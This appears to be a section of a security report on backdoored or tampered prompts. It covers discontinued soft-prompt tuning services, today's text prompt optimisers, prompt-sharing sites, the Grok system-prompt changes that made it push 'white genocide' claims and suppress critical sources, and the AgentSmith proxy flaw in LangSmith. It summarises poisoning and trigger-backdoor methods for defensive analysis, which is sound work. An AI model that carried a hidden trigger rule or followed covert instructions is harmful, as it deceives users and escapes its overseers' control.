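The soft-prompt experiments assume that customers can have someone else train a prompt. IBM and NVIDIA used to offer this, but neither lists it now. The optimisers that Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer in late 2026 rewrite a customer's prompt and return it as ordinary text, which exposes customers to different attacks.

### Soft-prompt services that have gone

IBM's prompt-tuning service was the closest to the one in the experiments. Customers of watsonx.ai, IBM's platform for building AI applications, uploaded pairs of inputs and desired outputs. According to IBM's *Prompt tuning*, the service then trained a soft prompt, which IBM called a "prompt vector". Customers could supply words as a starting point, but training changed the prompt's values, so nobody could read the result.

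IBM's *Methods for tuning foundation models* calls the result of prompt tuning a "tuned model asset". When a customer sent text to the asset, the service added the trained vector and passed both to the shared base model, which returned an answer. IBM ran the model and could have changed those answers directly, so it had little reason to plant a backdoor in the vector. The more realistic danger was that a customer would unknowingly upload poisoned training data.

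By July 2025, IBM's *Choosing a foundation model to tune* listed only two base models for prompt tuning. One was IBM's granite-13b-instruct-v2. The other was flan-t5-xl-3b, a larger relative of the T5 model on which PPT had achieved attack success rates close to 100%.

IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* announced on 19 June 2025 that prompt tuning would end, and IBM removed it from all its data centres on 16 October. In December, IBM also removed it from the edition that customers install themselves. According to IBM's *What's new and changed in watsonx.ai*, upgrading deletes existing prompt-tuning deployments, so a customer who has not upgraded may still be running one.

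NVIDIA announced early access to NeMo Customizer, its software for adapting language models, with two methods, LoRA and P-tuning. An older reference page for programmers, NVIDIA's *CustomizationTrainingOptionParam*, still includes P-tuning, but *Customization Concepts* now lists LoRA as the only method that trains a small set of parameters. *Customization Job Reference* lists three options for customers: a LoRA adapter, an adapter merged into the base model, or retraining of all the weights.

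NVIDIA's customers can run the software on their own machines and choose the base model, including compatible models from Hugging Face. Because they don't need an outside provider to do the training, the main risks are poisoned data and poisoned base models.

The switch from soft prompts to LoRA helps defenders in one way, because PEFTGuard and similar detectors exist for LoRA adapters. A customer who has only a merged model can subtract the original weights to recover the weight changes that such a detector needs. However, the detectors were much less reliable against unfamiliar attacks.

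### Optimisers that return ordinary text

Google's main optimiser starts from a customer's system instructions and a set of sample prompts. Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* recommends 50 to 100 samples but says five can be enough. The service repeatedly rewrites the instructions, tests each version on the samples and keeps the highest-scoring one. It can also add some of the samples to the prompt as worked examples. The customer chooses which Google model to optimise for and receives the result in their own cloud storage. Google also offers a faster optimiser that rewrites a single prompt without samples and is not tied to a particular model.

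Amazon offers two prompt optimisers on Bedrock, its service for using models from several companies. The simple one, which AWS's *Optimize a prompt* describes, rewrites a prompt of up to about 1,000 tokens for a model the customer selects, and shows the old and new versions side by side. The advanced one, which Amazon launched on 14 May 2026, uses sample inputs, a scoring method and, optionally, correct answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026), customers can compare results on up to five models and receive the original and final prompts with their scores.

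OpenAI's optimiser is a chat page where a developer enters a prompt and gets a revised one back. In *Prompt optimizer*, OpenAI advises developers always to review the new prompt by hand before using it. A second version bases its revisions on a dataset of good and bad ratings, written criticism and automatic scores. OpenAI scheduled that version and Evals, its platform for testing prompts and models, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

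OpenAI set the same date for ending reusable prompts, which it stored on its platform, and told developers to move the text into their own code. This should make tampering easier to notice, because changes to the prompt then go through whatever review the developer uses for code.

| Service | What the customer receives | Can the customer read it? | Choice of base model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
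| IBM prompt tuning | Access to a model with a trained vector | No | Two models by mid-2025 | Withdrawn |
| NVIDIA NeMo Customizer | LoRA adapter or changed weights | No | Any supported model | Offered, with no P-tuning listed |
| Google data-driven optimiser | Instructions, worked examples or both | Yes | Google models | Offered |
| Amazon Bedrock optimisers | Rewritten prompt | Yes | Supported models from several companies | Offered |
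| OpenAI chat optimiser | Rewritten prompt | Yes | No target model specified | Offered |

PPT and TrojFSP do not apply to the three text optimisers, which return no trained vectors. TrojLLM's token sequences could run on the same models but would look out of place among the fluent instructions that these services return. In Google's published example, the optimiser turns instructions for a cooking teacher into a few sentences about a skilled chef advising an intern.

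The experiments with readable prompts and misleading feedback are more relevant. Google lets customers write their own scoring function, and anyone who gained control of it could reward harmful answers, as the attackers did in the study by Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues. Amazon's advanced optimiser and OpenAI's dataset version also depend on scores. That study tested attacks on the research optimisers TextGrad and Trace, so its success rates may not carry over to these products.

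Google's option to add worked examples could also let in a backdoor like ICLAttack's, which uses correctly labelled examples that share a trigger sentence. An outsider would first have to get such examples into the customer's samples. The optimiser would then have to select several of them, and there is no particular reason to expect it to choose them over others. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

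### Where people share prompts

OpenAI's GPT Store, where people offer customised versions of ChatGPT, is the largest collection with a published size. Chen and colleagues quote a total of more than three million since the store opened. This figure is second-hand and does not measure how many are still used.

Hiding an assistant's instructions from its users protects the builder's work but would also hide a malicious rule. Chen and colleagues say that assistants may undergo security review and policy enforcement before publication. They give no figures for how many assistants are reviewed or how often review catches hidden rules.

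People also share prompts as text that others can download and read. Pham and Le name the marketplace FlowGPT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as places where an attacker could upload a poisoned prompt. They suggest that a site might screen uploads for improbable wording, but do not document what screening either site does. Such a filter could miss their PARASITE prompts, which contain small spelling mistakes, because ordinary prompts often contain mistakes too. Each poisoned prompt cost about $2 to produce, so an attacker could afford to upload many.

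Developers have their own prompt exchanges, such as the public Prompt Hub in LangSmith, a platform from the company LangChain for building and testing applications. Entries in the hub can contain whole agents, with model settings as well as text, and these settings turned out to be a security problem.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

The best-known incident involving an altered prompt affected Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an answer about violence against white farmers.

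xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, says that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible, but said that the change had bypassed its review process and that it would add checks on what its employees could alter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

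Users could see that something was wrong because Grok posted its replies in public and kept bringing up South Africa where it was irrelevant. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. The instruction may have been meant to apply only when someone asked about South Africa. If it had worked that way, far fewer people would have seen its effects, and they might have taken the answers for an ordinary bias in the model.

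An earlier change to Grok's prompt came closer to a written backdoor rule, because it affected answers on one topic and presumably left most others alone. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, in February 2025 Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

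Both changes were instructions in plain language, not backdoors made by optimising a prompt to respond to a hidden trigger. According to xAI, the attacker was an insider acting without the provider's approval, a kind of attacker that the experiments rarely consider.

After the May incident, xAI promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing its system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can search the published prompts for suspicious rules, but they still have to trust that the running system uses them.

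### The flaws in LangSmith's Prompt Hub

In June 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed a flaw, which it called AgentSmith, in the Prompt Hub. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. An attacker could upload an agent whose settings sent its traffic through the attacker's proxy, a server that relays messages between an application and a model. Anyone who adopted the agent would then send their prompts and API keys, the secret codes that give access to paid services, through that server.

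The proxy could also alter the model's responses. Alger (2025), in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses*, reports that Noma's researchers showed how the proxy could impersonate a language model. An attacker could use this to return false answers only when a request contained a chosen word. To the user, this would look the same as a backdoored prompt, even if the prompt were harmless. Auditing or replacing the prompt would not help if the proxy setting stayed in place.

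AgentSmith was a flaw in how the hub handled settings and did not involve a trained prompt. Researchers found it, and LangChain fixed it in November 2024, months before the public disclosure. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* says that the fix took eight days and consisted of warnings. Users now see one warning when they copy an agent with a custom proxy and another on the agent's page. A user who ignores both can presumably still adopt a malicious agent.

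LangChain said the flaw affected only people who chose to use malicious public prompts, a small part of its user base. This statement describes who was exposed but does not establish whether an attacker ever exploited the flaw.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) describes a related weakness in the software kit that developers use to download prompts from the hub. Downloads can include program objects and model settings that affect how an application runs, but older versions of the kit treated a stranger's public prompt in the same way as one from the developer's own organisation. Version 0.8.0 for Python and version 0.6.0 for JavaScript and TypeScript fix this. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

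The new versions don't protect against an attacker who takes over an account inside the organisation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations treat prompts as executable configuration and review them as carefully as program code. This advice also fits AgentSmith and the chat-template attack by Fogel and colleagues, in which the harmful part was a setting or code that came with the text.

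### No confirmed case, and no systematic search

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a backdoored soft or optimised prompt in a service. For soft prompts, one likely reason is that attackers had few opportunities. IBM kept its customers' trained vectors inside its own system and has withdrawn the service, while NVIDIA's customers could do the training themselves. PPT's attacker would need strangers to trade soft prompts on a large scale, and such trading does not seem to have developed.

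Attackers also have easier options. A malicious proxy can steal API keys that are worth money immediately, and an insider can change a chatbot's answers by typing a sentence. A trained backdoor takes more work and is useful only if the attacker can later get the trigger into the right system.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no poisoned prompts exist, because a backdoor is designed to go unnoticed. If a spam filter passes one message containing the trigger "cf", it appears to have made an ordinary mistake. For a report to appear, the victim would have to suspect the prompt, test it with the right trigger and publish the result. Nobody appears to systematically scan the prompts that are in use.

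How much the silence should count depends on the probability *d* that an existing backdoor would have been discovered and reported. For someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that at least one poisoned prompt is in use and that none is, Bayes' rule gives

P(exists | no report) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

Suppose the probability that someone has planted such a backdoor in a service in use starts at 50%. If a planted backdoor had a 10% chance of being reported, the lack of a report lowers that probability only to 47%. If a thorough search had raised the chance of a report to 90%, the lack of one would lower the probability to 9%. Nobody has measured the chance of a report, but it is probably much closer to 10% because there has been no systematic search.

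A random sample could provide better evidence. If an auditor checked about 30,000 of the three million assistants in the GPT Store and found no backdoors, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 had one. The store could still contain almost 300 backdoored assistants. This assumes that the auditor detects every backdoor in the sample. If the detector caught only 80% of them, the sample would have to be about 37,000.

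At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sample of that size would produce about 370 false alarms to check by hand. OpenAI is the obvious organisation to do this because it hosts the instructions that other people can't see.
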